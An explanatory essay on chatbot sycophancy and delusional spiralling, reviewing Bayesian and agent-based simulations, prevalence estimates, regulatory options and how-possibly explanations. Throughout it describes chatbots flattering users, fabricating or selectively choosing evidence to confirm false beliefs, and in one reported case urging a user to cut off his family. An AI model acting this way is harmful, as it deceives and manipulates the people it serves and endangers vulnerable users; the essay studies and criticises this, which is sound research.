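# Should simulations of possible harm shape AI design and oversight before the harm is confirmed?

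## What does it mean to act on a simulated harm?

Researchers who study how people use artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes find a harm in a simulation before anyone has confirmed it in people. A simulation here is a computer run of a model whose rules represent how people, AI systems or both behave. Much of the recent argument is about sycophancy in chatbots such as ChatGPT, which is the tendency to agree with and validate what a user says whether or not it is true. Since 2025, newspapers have published accounts of users who grew increasingly confident of something false over a long conversation. Researchers call this pattern a delusional spiral.

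Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion. No study has yet shown that sycophancy does this to real people, and *Characterizing the spiral*, a narrative review of the evidence, found no reported case that established a causal link between using AI and developing a delusion. But hundreds of millions of people talk to these products every week, so developers have to decide whether to change their chatbots, and regulators whether to make them. Waiting leaves users exposed if the harm is real, but acting on a harm that isn't real costs money and may take away something users value. Waiting for stronger evidence may not help much either, because the best test, an experiment that deliberately varies the chatbot's behaviour, would be unethical,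 as Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion*.

### Three kinds of simulation

The smallest simulations consist of a few equations about one user and one chatbot. They often assume the user reasons by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for changing one's confidence in a claim given new evidence. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The bigger the ratio between the two, the further confidence should move.

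Suppose a woman gives even odds to a vaccine's being safe. On any given day the news carries a reassuring headline with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous (the probabilities come from Chandra and colleagues). Today's headline is reassuring. Picture 100 women in her position, 50 of them facing a safe vaccine and 50 a dangerous one. Thirty of the women with the safe vaccine see a reassuring headline, and so do 20 of the women with the dangerous one. That makes 50 readers of reassuring headlines, of whom 30 face a safe vaccine, so her confidence should rise from 0.5 to 0.6. In symbols:

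$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{headline}) = \frac{0.5 \times 3/5}{0.5 \times 3/5 + 0.5 \times 2/5} = 0.6$$

Dividing 3/5 by 2/5 gives a Bayes factor of 1.5, which means the evidence is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each reassuring headline multiplies her odds by 1.5, so a second one raises her probability to about 0.69, and twelve raise it above 0.99. This multiplication is valid only if the headlines reach her by chance. If a friend who knows what she hopes to hear selects them, each has a Bayes factor below 1.5, but she will keep multiplying by 1.5 if she doesn't know about the friend.

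*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) puts a chatbot in the friend's place. The model assumes that the user updates correctly, that the chatbot generates examples as if her stated guess were true, and that she takes those examples for independent evidence. It follows algebraically that, across many such users, opinion moves no closer to the truth. When chance plays a larger part, researchers simulate the same conversation thousands of times and count how often it ends badly. Neither method requires observing people as they use a chatbot, which is both the attraction of these models and their obvious weakness.

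Agent-based models do something similar for whole populations. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes the technique as simulating how individual behaviours and local rules produce large-scale patterns. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot.) Traditionally, a programmer writes the rules by hand. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, give the example of a trader who buys a resource when its price and her needs reach set levels. Many recent builders instead give a language model a description of a person and let it produce the decisions.

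Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, did it both ways. Their formal model has one AI adviser and a crowd of people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The adviser learns from the crowd, the crowd learns from the adviser, and nobody allows for the fact that they are partly hearing their own opinions back. With $N-1$ people, the group locks in to a false estimate whenever

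$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. For a crowd of 100, weights just above 0.1 are enough. In the language-model version, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, consulted an "authority" that had aggregated all their opinions, and revised. On all four questions the researchers tried, the group ended up bunched near one extreme.

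The formal model's assumptions about who listens to whom, and how much, are easy to see. The language-model version assumes that GPT-4.1-Nano, told that it has "high trust" in an authority, revises an opinion roughly as a trusting person would, which is a bigger assumption and harder to inspect. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) objects that builders typically check whether such agents stay in role and sound plausible, although the science requires agents that make decisions the way people do. Qiu and colleagues call their simulations simplified and want randomised trials with human subjects.

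Some tests use simulated users, which are language models or scripts that play the human side of a conversation. The chatbot is the actual commercial product, and only the person is artificial. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 play a user who opens with a conspiracy theory, a manic idea or homemade physics, and kept each conversation going for 20 turns. Research assistants graded every reply from ChatGPT for behaviours such as pushing back, escalating, or treating a delusional premise as true. From these grades, the researchers calculated how often and how strongly the chatbot misbehaved over 56 conversations. They could not measure changes in users' beliefs because no human users took part.

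This method assumes that the artificial user talks as a real one would, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found the simulators too cooperative, too uniform in style, and lacking the frustration and ambiguity of real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated how well an AI agent would do with real Americans on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Both comparisons concern practical errands. It is unknown whether simulators are better or worse at imitating someone with a delusion, though it would be surprising if they were better.

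Testing the "actual product" also needs care, because the results can depend on how researchers access the model. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same ChatGPT models through the ordinary chat window and through the programming interface that researchers normally use. The older model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the programming interface.

### Four claims that sound alike

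"Sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spirals" can mean at least four things, and they are easy to confuse. The title of Chandra and colleagues' paper uses "cause" without qualification, while the abstract adds "in this model".

1. The harm can occur in the model.
2. The harm can occur in the world.
3. The harm does occur in the world.
4. The harm is common enough to matter.

Running a simulation shows whether the harm can occur in the model, and anyone with the code can repeat the run. To claim that the harm can occur in the world, one must also show that the model's assumptions hold for at least some real people and some real chatbots. Reproducing the outcome doesn't show this, because a simulation may reach delusion by a mechanism that has no counterpart in anyone's head. Zhao and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales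 will multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way. Philosophers call an account that shows only how something could happen a how-possibly explanation.

Confirming that a harm occurs requires evidence from real people or real use that the mechanism operates, and how strongly. Plenty of evidence shows that people have developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered from affected users and their families. Clinicians coded delusional beliefs in 102 of the accounts, 50 of which also described the chatbot validating the belief. However, these people came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, nobody verified their accounts, and the researchers state that the data provide no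 evidence of causality.

Mehta and colleagues got closer with the chat logs of 19 people. A statistical model in which the chatbot's delusional messages influence the user's later ones fitted the logs much better than a model without that influence. As they say, this shows dependence over time, and an unobserved third factor could be influencing both the chatbot's and the user's messages. The rest of the literature is thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", the popular name for such cases. Six were conceptual and the other was a vignette or benchmark study.

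Sycophancy has been shown to affect people's judgement, though. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that a single sycophantic conversation can leave people with more extreme political views and less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. It has not been confirmed that such shifts can lead to delusions.

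The best figures so far on how common this harm is measure different things. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on a study of medical records at Vanderbilt University in the United States, gives 28 patients whose condition worsened through their use of a chatbot, or 0.013% of everyone who received psychiatric care there. The chatbot amplified already distorted ideas in 18 of them and triggered symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. The true figure may well be higher, because clinicians who never asked about chatbots would not have recorded their effects.

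OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) studies users rather than patients and estimates that about 0.07% of those active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be around 560,000 of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The estimate doesn't establish that these people were ill or that ChatGPT caused their signs, and many would presumably have shown the same signs without it. OpenAI also warns that searches for rare conditions produce false alarms. For example, if one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people it will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and about 10,000 who are well.

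Whether a harm happens often enough to matter depends partly on how severe it is. Four of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied describe a death by suicide, and a harm that severe can matter at rates that would be trivial for a headache.

### The range of responses

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism that they call provisional, and they also discuss clinical, design and regulatory strategies. Considering strategies this early can be reasonable, because some need very little evidence to justify them. The table lists strategies roughly from least to most burdensome.

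| Response | What it costs if the harm is not real | What should be credible first |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a study | Researchers' time and money | The harm occurs in a model with sensible assumptions |
| Monitor for the effect | Staff, and some of the users' privacy | The harm could occur among real users |
| Add a pre-release test | Computing, grading, perhaps a delay | The harm could occur, and the test picks up the behaviour behind it |
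| Change a default | Whatever users liked about the old one | The harm is likely or grave enough to outweigh that loss |
| Warn users | Attention, and trust in later warnings | The harm probably occurs, and a warning would reduce it |
| Require a change by law | Compliance by every firm, and a rule that is slow to undo | The harm does occur, and firms will not fix it themselves |
| Ban a product | Everything good the product did | The harm is common or grave, and nothing milder works |

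The rows are only loosely ordered. Writing a warning takes less work than building a new default, and a badly designed pre-release test could delay a good product for months. Still, the early rows are clearly easier to justify. A study is worth funding because the harm is unconfirmed, so it would be absurd to require confirmation first. Monitoring is nearly as easy to defend. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is an example of monitoring. It analyzed real conversations and found that sycophantic validation was the most common way a chatbot risked distorting a user's picture of reality.

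Acting on a simulated harm starts to burden users when it changes a default, and the change affects all of them at once. People notice when a chatbot flatters them less. In a user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that most users, given a choice, picked the sycophantic version because the conversation was easy and they felt understood. Losing that version is a real loss to them, even if their preference is mistaken. Warnings leave the choice with the user, but they work only if people who learn about the flattery then discount it. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and liked it.

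Whether a simulated harm should inform a decision depends on the decision. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the harm is real can consistently fund a study, ask for monitoring and oppose a ban. Two people who seem to disagree about the worth of simulations may be thinking of different rows of the table.

The responses also differ in how much people can learn from them. A study or monitoring programme produces the missing evidence, and a developer that first changes its default for half its users can compare the two groups. A ban removes the users researchers would need to observe, so a mistaken ban may take a long time to detect.

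## What does the model of delusional spiralling show?

Chandra and colleagues model a long conversation as a repeated exchange about one yes-or-no fact, $H$. In their example, $H=1$ means that vaccines are safe, $H=0$ means that they are dangerous, and the truth is always $H=1$. The model is small enough that a reader can check much of it with a pocket calculator, which is worth doing because the results depend more on a few settings than the paper's title suggests.

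### One round of the conversation

Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says "safe" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two headlines, which follow the 3/5 and 2/5 probabilities of the earlier vaccine example. It doesn't know whether vaccines are safe.
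3. The chatbot tells her about one headline, truthfully or not.
4. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule and takes the result into the next round.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it to her accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever would most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. The sycophancy rate, $\pi$, is the probability that the chatbot behaves sycophantically in any given round. If she says that vaccines are safe, a sycophantic chatbot gives her a reassuring headline, because it is trying to reinforce her opinion and not to talk her into anything false.

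How the user interprets a reply depends on what she believes about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues begin with a "naive" user, whose only mistake is to assume that every reply is impartial, whatever the value of $\pi$.

The researchers define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user's confidence in the falsehood reaches at least 99% at any point. The threshold represents the confidence at which somebody might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. Each user starts at 50% confidence and talks for 100 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

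As a rough guide to real chatbots, the paper cites a benchmark called SycEval, which put the sycophancy rate of leading chatbots at 50% to 70%. But SycEval measures how easily a chatbot gives way when a user disputes a factual answer, not how often it chooses the most flattering piece of evidence in an ordinary reply, so it is hard to know where a real chatbot would fall on the model's scale.

### Why naive users spiral

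Each alarming headline now multiplies the naive user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by the Bayes factor of 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by it. She needs odds of 99 to 1 to pass the threshold. Since $1.5^{11}$ is about 86 and $1.5^{12}$ is about 130, she gets there once she has heard 12 more alarming headlines than reassuring ones.

An honest chatbot rarely brings this about, because only 40% of its headlines are alarming. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of the alarming ones ever getting 12 ahead is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%. With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance of an alarming reply depends on what the user already thinks. If $p$ is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous,

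$$P(\text{alarming reply}) = \pi p + 0.4\,(1-\pi)$$

The first term covers the rounds in which the chatbot flatters her, and the second covers the rounds in which it is honest. The table shows the result for several values of $\pi$.

| Sycophancy rate π | Chance of an alarming reply if she is undecided | Chance if she is 90% convinced of the danger | Confidence above which most replies are alarming |
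|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | none |
| 0.1 | 41% | 45% | none |
| 0.2 | 42% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 50% |

At $\pi=0.8$, the view an undecided user settles on depends largely on chance. If she happens to get a few alarming replies, she becomes more likely to voice alarm, which brings more alarming replies, and soon four in five replies point the wrong way. A few reassuring replies can start the same process towards the truth. The simulated users therefore split into two camps, one nearly certain of the truth and the other nearly certain of the falsehood. At $\pi=1$, the evidence has no connection to the world, and half of the users end up in each camp.

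Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* with 50 rounds per conversation and got similar results. Of the naive users, 44.5% became deluded at $\pi=0.8$ and 50.6% at $\pi=1$.

Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals than with an honest chatbot at every sycophancy rate they tried, even 0.1. But when the rate, $\pi$, is below 1/6, most replies favour the truth however deluded the user is, so someone who reaches 99% confidence in the false belief will usually drift back. She still counts as a catastrophic spiral, because the definition includes anyone who ever reaches that level. That is defensible if she acts on the belief before she recovers, for example by cancelling her appointment the same afternoon. Still, her spiral is a run of bad luck that flattery has made slightly more likely, whereas at $\pi=0.8$ the user's delusion prompts replies that strengthen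 it.

To separate flattery from plain unreliability, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that makes up headlines at random, regardless of what the user thinks. It deluded some users too, but the sycophantic chatbot deluded significantly more at every rate above zero. The gap is easy to calculate at $\pi=1$, where random invention amounts to tossing a coin. In 100 tosses, heads has about a 23% chance of being 12 ahead at some point, compared with the 50% for flattery. So flattery roughly doubles the chance of delusion, and the rest comes from users trusting random headlines.

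### Truthful chatbots and warned users

One remedy that Chandra and colleagues tested is to stop the chatbot from inventing anything. Their "factual sycophant" reports only true headlines but picks whichever of two suits the user better. When she voices alarm about vaccines, it shows her an alarming headline if at least one of the two is alarming, which has a probability of $1-(3/5)^2$, or 64%. When she says vaccines are safe, it shows her an alarming headline only if both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. For an undecided user this averages 40%, the same as with an honest chatbot. Even a chatbot that always flatters her will show her more alarm than reassurance only after she has become, by chance, about 71% convinced of the danger.

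Spirals are therefore rarer than with a chatbot that lies, though the researchers still found significantly more than the baseline from $\pi=0.1$ upwards. This remedy looks more effective than it should because they gave the chatbot only two headlines to choose from, "for convenience of simulation". A real chatbot has far more than ten true things it could say about vaccines. Even with ten headlines, the simulated chatbot would have at least one alarming headline available more than 99% of the time, and selecting true ones would work almost as well as inventing them.

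The other remedy is to warn the user. An "informed" user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often it does so ($\pi$). She starts out considering every value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, then estimates both $\pi$ and the truth about vaccines as the conversation goes on. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with her, she concludes that it is flattering her and discounts what it tells her.

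Informed users spiral far less often, but their rate is still significantly above the honest baseline for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. It declines from 0.6 onwards because heavy flattery is easy to spot. Chandra and colleagues compare the raised rate to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can increase convictions by choosing what evidence to present, even if the judge knows the strategy.

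Averaged over all sycophancy rates, no more than about 1% of informed users can spiral, whatever strategy the chatbot uses, provided they know the strategy. An informed user has a correct picture of the chatbot, so when she is 99% sure of something, she is right about 99 times in 100 on average. Imagine 100 informed users in a world where vaccines are dangerous and 100 in a world where they are safe, with each chatbot's sycophancy rate drawn at random. At most 100 users can correctly become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. For that confidence to be right 99% of the time, only about one user in the safe world can reach it by mistake.

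Konigsberg's figures fit this limit. Fewer than 0.2% of his informed users were deluded at any sycophancy rate. But he ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting for these users, so 0.2% is two or three users, and he counted only those who were still deluded at the end. His results therefore can't confirm or contradict the small increases that Chandra and colleagues found with 10,000 conversations.

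Combining the remedies makes spirals rarer than among naive users, but they still become more common as $\pi$ rises and are significantly above the baseline from $\pi = 0.2$ upward. For informed users, a flattering chatbot that says only true things is more dangerous than one that lies, probably because a biased selection of true facts looks more like honest reporting than convenient inventions do.

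### How much depends on the settings

Chandra and colleagues describe their settings as arbitrary but plausible, and they report that the pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. For example, raising the user's initial confidence in the truth lowers the number of spirals in every condition but doesn't change how the conditions compare. This kind of check, called robustness analysis, matters a great deal in judging a simulation's worth.

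They are right about small changes. If the naive user starts out 60% confident that vaccines are safe and talks to a chatbot that always flatters, her chance of spiralling falls from 50% to about 26%, which is still far higher than with an honest chatbot.

Suppose she starts out 90% confident. To spiral, she first has to say "dangerous", which she does with probability 0.1. The chatbot agrees, her confidence in the danger rises to 14%, and she has to say it again. The chance that she says it six times in a row, which would take her confidence in the danger just past 50%, is about 1 in 8,000. Counting every other route as well, her chance of a catastrophic spiral is about 1 in 4,400. With an honest chatbot, about 1 in 1,400 such users would reach the same point within 100 rounds, simply because of unlucky headlines. The chatbot that always flatters is therefore safer for her than the honest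 one, because what it keeps confirming is true. A chatbot that flatters half the time is worse than either, at about 1 in 400.

So the comparison between conditions does change if the user's starting belief shifts far enough. In this model, flattery amplifies whichever way the user already leans. Someone who begins 60% convinced that vaccines are dangerous has a 74% chance of spiralling with the constant flatterer. That case may be more relevant, because people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy or a homemade theory of physics presumably lean towards it already.

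It also follows that nobody should multiply the model's percentages by a number of real users. Chandra and colleagues come close to doing this when they warn that a slight increase can be dangerous at scale and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. The arithmetic is correct, but a 0.1% in the simulation depends on where the users start, and nobody has measured that.

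### Is an ideal reasoner the best case?

Chandra and colleagues link their simulation to humans by calling its ideal reasoner "a theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans". They write that if even this reasoner spirals, nobody should be surprised when people do. Konigsberg states the argument more strongly, saying that real humans are "certainly vulnerable".

The argument assumes that every departure from ideal reasoning makes people easier to fool, but some departures protect them. Suppose the chatbot flatters half the time, and a slow updater multiplies her odds by only 1.1 per alarming headline. In the table above, replies turn mostly alarming once the user's confidence in the danger passes 60%. The ideal reasoner reaches 60% after a single alarming headline, while the slow updater needs five more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, and until then the replies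 she gets favour the truth. Her slow updating would make her worse at learning from an honest chatbot, but it would also make this one less likely to mislead her.

Forgetting may help in the same way. In Chandra and colleagues' model, all replies count equally and their influence never fades, whereas in the model Mehta and colleagues fitted to real chat logs, influence builds up and then decays.

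People also leave the chat and hear from other sources. At $\pi=0.5$, a user who is fully convinced of the danger hears alarm in 70% of replies and reassurance in 30%, which strengthens her delusion by the equivalent of 0.4 alarming headlines per round. Each honest headline from elsewhere offsets 0.2 of that on average, so three per round would slowly change her mind if she gave them the same weight as the chatbot's replies. A user who stops within 11 rounds can't spiral, because spiralling takes at least 12 rounds even if the chatbot always agrees with her.

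The naive user also falls short of ideal because she is wrong about the chatbot. She updates perfectly, but on the assumption that it isn't flattering her. The rational user in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* makes the same mistake. The informed user is closer to ideal, and at most about 1% of informed users spiral on average. But she states opinions at random in proportion to her beliefs, whereas an ideal reasoner would sometimes argue the opposite side to see whether the chatbot agreed with that too.

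But many human failings make spiralling worse, and the protections against it can fail together. Chandra and colleagues open with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him but kept spiralling. He had also cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, which removed the people most likely to contradict it. The model's ideal reasoner may well represent the best case for someone like him.

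Experiments are needed to find out whether real people do better or worse than the simulated ones, and several have since tried to answer parts of that question. The model does show that misplaced trust is enough for a spiral, even without faulty reasoning about the evidence.

### Later models

Other researchers soon changed some of these assumptions. Gallacher made the chatbot's sycophancy respond to the user's satisfaction instead of fixing it in advance. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), this feedback between user and chatbot speeds up the spiral, and a chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone having built it that way. Gallacher's change seems realistic because developers train chatbots partly on users' approval. It also suggests that a single test of a new chatbot could understate how sycophantic it will become.

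The same three researchers built a model with a tipping point. In Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, belief is a continuous quantity $L$, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the delusion. If she has no bias of her own, it changes according to

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = aL - 2r\sinh L$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the flattery loop, which is how much the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she enjoys it. The rate $r$ is how readily she moves between the two views when left alone. The function $\sinh L$ is close to $L$ when $L$ is small and grows much faster than $L$ when $L$ is large. A slight lean therefore changes at a rate of about $(a-2r)L$. If $a$ is below $2r$, she returns to being undecided. If $a$ is above $2r$, the lean grows until the second term is as large as the first.

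When $a$ is twice the threshold, her confidence settles at about 90%. Holding it at 99% would require almost eleven times the threshold, so this equation produces strong opinions much more readily than near-certainty. Ghosh and colleagues also add outside evidence, and find that it can bring her back to reality if it is strong and authentic enough to overcome the loop.

If flattery causes harm only above some level, a developer only has to get below that level, whereas harm that grows steadily from zero is a reason to remove all flattery. Chandra and colleagues' results seem to show steady growth, since spirals exceed the baseline even at $\pi=0.1$. But their model also has a threshold, at $\pi=1/6$, below which no delusion can sustain itself, so it is more consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' model than it first appears. Ghosh and colleagues chose their values of $a$ and $r$ to illustrate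 the mathematics, so their threshold doesn't correspond to any known amount of flattery in a real product.

The two later papers that include other people both need careful reading. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, each user talks to a chatbot and to her neighbours in a social network of up to about 1,000 people. Without intervention, the network stays deluded. Adding a few well-connected "teachers" ends the delusion, and under a fixed budget a few teachers who learn quickly can do better than many who learn slowly. However, the teachers ignore their neighbours and grow more certain of the truth without limit, so they should be expected to succeed eventually, and the interesting result is how long they take.

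Konigsberg added a listener to the model, who talks to the user for ten rounds after her conversation with the chatbot and assumes she is an honest source. If the chatbot constantly flattered a naive user, the listener's confidence in the truth is on average 11.4 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been honest. If the user was informed, it is 9.8 points lower. Konigsberg concludes that being informed protects the user but does little to protect her friends, who pick up a "quiet" bias from her.

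Chandra and colleagues found that a user who realises her chatbot is extremely sycophantic learns nothing from it, and her belief stays near 50%. Her friend then learns nothing from her, but doesn't pick up a delusion either. Half of the naive users end up right and half wrong, so on average their friends also learn nothing. Konigsberg's measure compares both averages with the average for a friend of someone who learned the truth, so the two shortfalls are close. A good part of his "contagion" is probably missing knowledge. That is a real harm, but a warning label that turned deluded people into undecided ones would still have done a lot of good.

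### How the press and a UN body read it

*Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, ends with the sensible caveats that the model reduces complex beliefs to a binary question, that real users are likely to behave very differently, and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen with today's chatbots. A few paragraphs earlier, the article repeats the upper-bound argument, saying that real people "should be expected to fare worse". The second caveat weakens that claim, because users who behave very differently might fare better.

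*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, published by the United Nations University, a research body of the UN, goes much further and says the model proves that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism". Both parts of this claim are wrong. Even with a chatbot that always flatters, half of the naive users who start undecided become certain of the truth. Initial scepticism also matters, since starting 90% confident in the truth cuts the risk of spiralling with that chatbot from one in two to about one in 4,400.

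The post also describes a user whose idea gets bolder each time the chatbot approves of it. That may describe real cases fairly, but the simulated user always chooses between the same two statements. Someone at a ministry who read the post but not the paper would believe that mathematicians had proved the harm inevitable.

### What the model supports

Chandra and colleagues advise developers and policymakers to stop thinking of delusional spiralling as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking, or of insufficient vigilance. They recommend tackling sycophancy directly, because reducing hallucinations (a chatbot's false inventions) won't be enough. They expect awareness campaigns to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

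The model supports the advice on sycophancy best. A chatbot that tells only the truth can still mislead a trusting user by choosing which facts to share, and having more facts to choose from makes this worse, so the conclusion would hold in a more realistic version of that setting. The simulations don't show that sycophancy is "the root cause", because a chatbot that invents things at random also deludes people in the model. Removing sycophancy but not the inventions would solve only part of the problem.

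The model also supports the expectation that awareness campaigns won't eliminate delusional spiralling. But this is a weak claim, because even an honest chatbot occasionally deludes someone. The simulated warning is also far better than any real one, because the user learns the chatbot's exact strategy and applies the lesson flawlessly in every round. A banner reading "this chatbot may agree with you too much" would surely achieve less, though the simulation doesn't measure how much less.

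The recommendation against blaming users is the weakest as written. The simulations show that a spiral *can* happen to someone who reasons flawlessly from what she believes about the chatbot, but they can't show that this happened to Torres or anyone else. Some real cases may involve faulty reasoning or illness. The part about vigilance has even less support, because the naive user's one mistake is a lack of vigilance, and most of the spirals went away when Chandra and colleagues made her more vigilant. There are decent reasons not to blame people for trusting a product that its maker presents as helpful, but those reasons don't come from the model.

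## What does a simulation establish when it shows that a harm can happen?

Chandra and colleagues' simulation may show how someone could come to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, as Eugene Torres did. It can't be a literal account of how Torres came to believe this, because nobody reasons as well as the simulated users. William Dray introduced the idea of explaining how something could have happened in 1957, when writing about history, and philosophers have argued about the value of such explanations ever since. Many of the useful examples come from economics and simulations of how scientists work.

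### Two meanings of "possible"

A how-actually explanation has the form "$p$ because $q$, under conditions $c$". For chatbots, $p$ might be a user's false certainty, $q$ the chatbot's flattery, and $c$ the other necessary conditions, such as the user's trust in the chatbot and the length of the conversation. A how-possibly explanation puts "it is possible that" in front of the whole sentence.

Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, points out that researchers often can't say which conditions $c$ produce the outcome. She calls such explanations "epistemically opaque" and thinks that most highly simplified models offer nothing better when they are new. Researchers know that the outcome can arise somehow, but they can't reliably say what would happen if the circumstances changed. Once they can list the conditions, they have what she calls a causal how-possibly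 explanation, even if they don't know whether those conditions hold anywhere. The model of delusional spiralling goes some way towards this, because it has few enough conditions that researchers can change each one separately and see the effect.

The word "possible" also needs defining. General Motors discontinued an electric car, the EV1, in 2002. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2021), in *How-possibly explanations in economics*, consider the suggestion that the company did so under pressure from Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation. This is logically possible, but Opus Dei didn't have the economic influence to stop a big company from pursuing a viable project. Logical possibility excludes so little that it is rarely worth establishing. They then distinguish what is possible for all we know (epistemic possibility) from what is possible given how the world works, whether or not it has ever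 happened (objective possibility).

Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien illustrate epistemic possibility with Paul Krugman's work on trade. Economists used to explain trade by the differences between countries, with each country exporting what it was comparatively good at making. But by the late twentieth century, similar countries were selling each other similar goods, such as cars for cars. In 1979 Krugman built a simple model in which countries with the same tastes, technology and resources trade anyway, because producing on a larger scale is cheaper. Nothing that economists knew ruled this out as the real reason. Krugman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008, although the prize committee acknowledged that tests of a model combining his account with the older one had given mixed results. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien therefore conclude that he won it for something less than a how-actually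 explanation.

An explanation like Krugman's stops being possible in this sense if evidence shows that its supposed cause was absent, or if that cause couldn't account for the difference in question. Critics of a later Krugman model, about why industry clusters, complained that it couldn't explain why a cluster formed in one place and not another. Chandra and colleagues' model has a similar limit. Two simulated users with the same starting belief and the same chatbot can end up on opposite sides only because of luck. The model has no other explanation for why Torres spiralled when other users of the same product didn't, and luck may be the wrong one.

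A 2002 simulation by Robert Axelrod and colleagues illustrates objective possibility. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does worse if everyone cheats. Earlier research had concentrated on players who live in clusters and keep meeting the same neighbours, and some of it assumed that cooperation needs such clusters. In the simulation, players either had fixed neighbours, kept partners drawn at random once, or got new random partners every round. Players who kept their random partners did as well as those with fixed neighbours, and both did better than players whose partners kept changing, so cooperation does not need geographic clusters.

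The simulation challenged the claim that cooperation requires clusters, and one possible exception is enough to refute that claim. This holds even though people at the time did not live in stable random networks, so the simulation couldn't have explained any cooperation that existed. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien add that social networking services have since arguably created such networks.

### Which kind does a regulator need?

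A regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot is harming its users today needs an explanation that is possible given what is currently known. The less research there is on users, the more harms are possible in this sense. That possibility is a good reason to look for evidence, but it gives little basis for predicting what the search will find.

A regulator assessing a product before its release, or judging a developer's claim that some feature makes a harm impossible, needs to know what could happen under conditions that may not exist yet. The fact that no current user faces those conditions is a weak objection, as Axelrod's networks illustrate. But the simulated harm must be consistent with what people know about psychology and chatbots as well as with the laws of probability.

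Economists have had this argument about general equilibrium, the theory that prices could balance supply and demand in every market at once. In Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien's account, Mark Blaug thought the proofs concerned a virtual economy and belonged to mathematics. Wade Hands replies that a perfectly competitive economy breaks no law of nature and that a few sectors, such as agriculture, come close to perfect competition. One could defend the simulated user in the same way. No one updates their beliefs perfectly, but plenty of people take a chatbot's replies as sincere and shift their views towards them.

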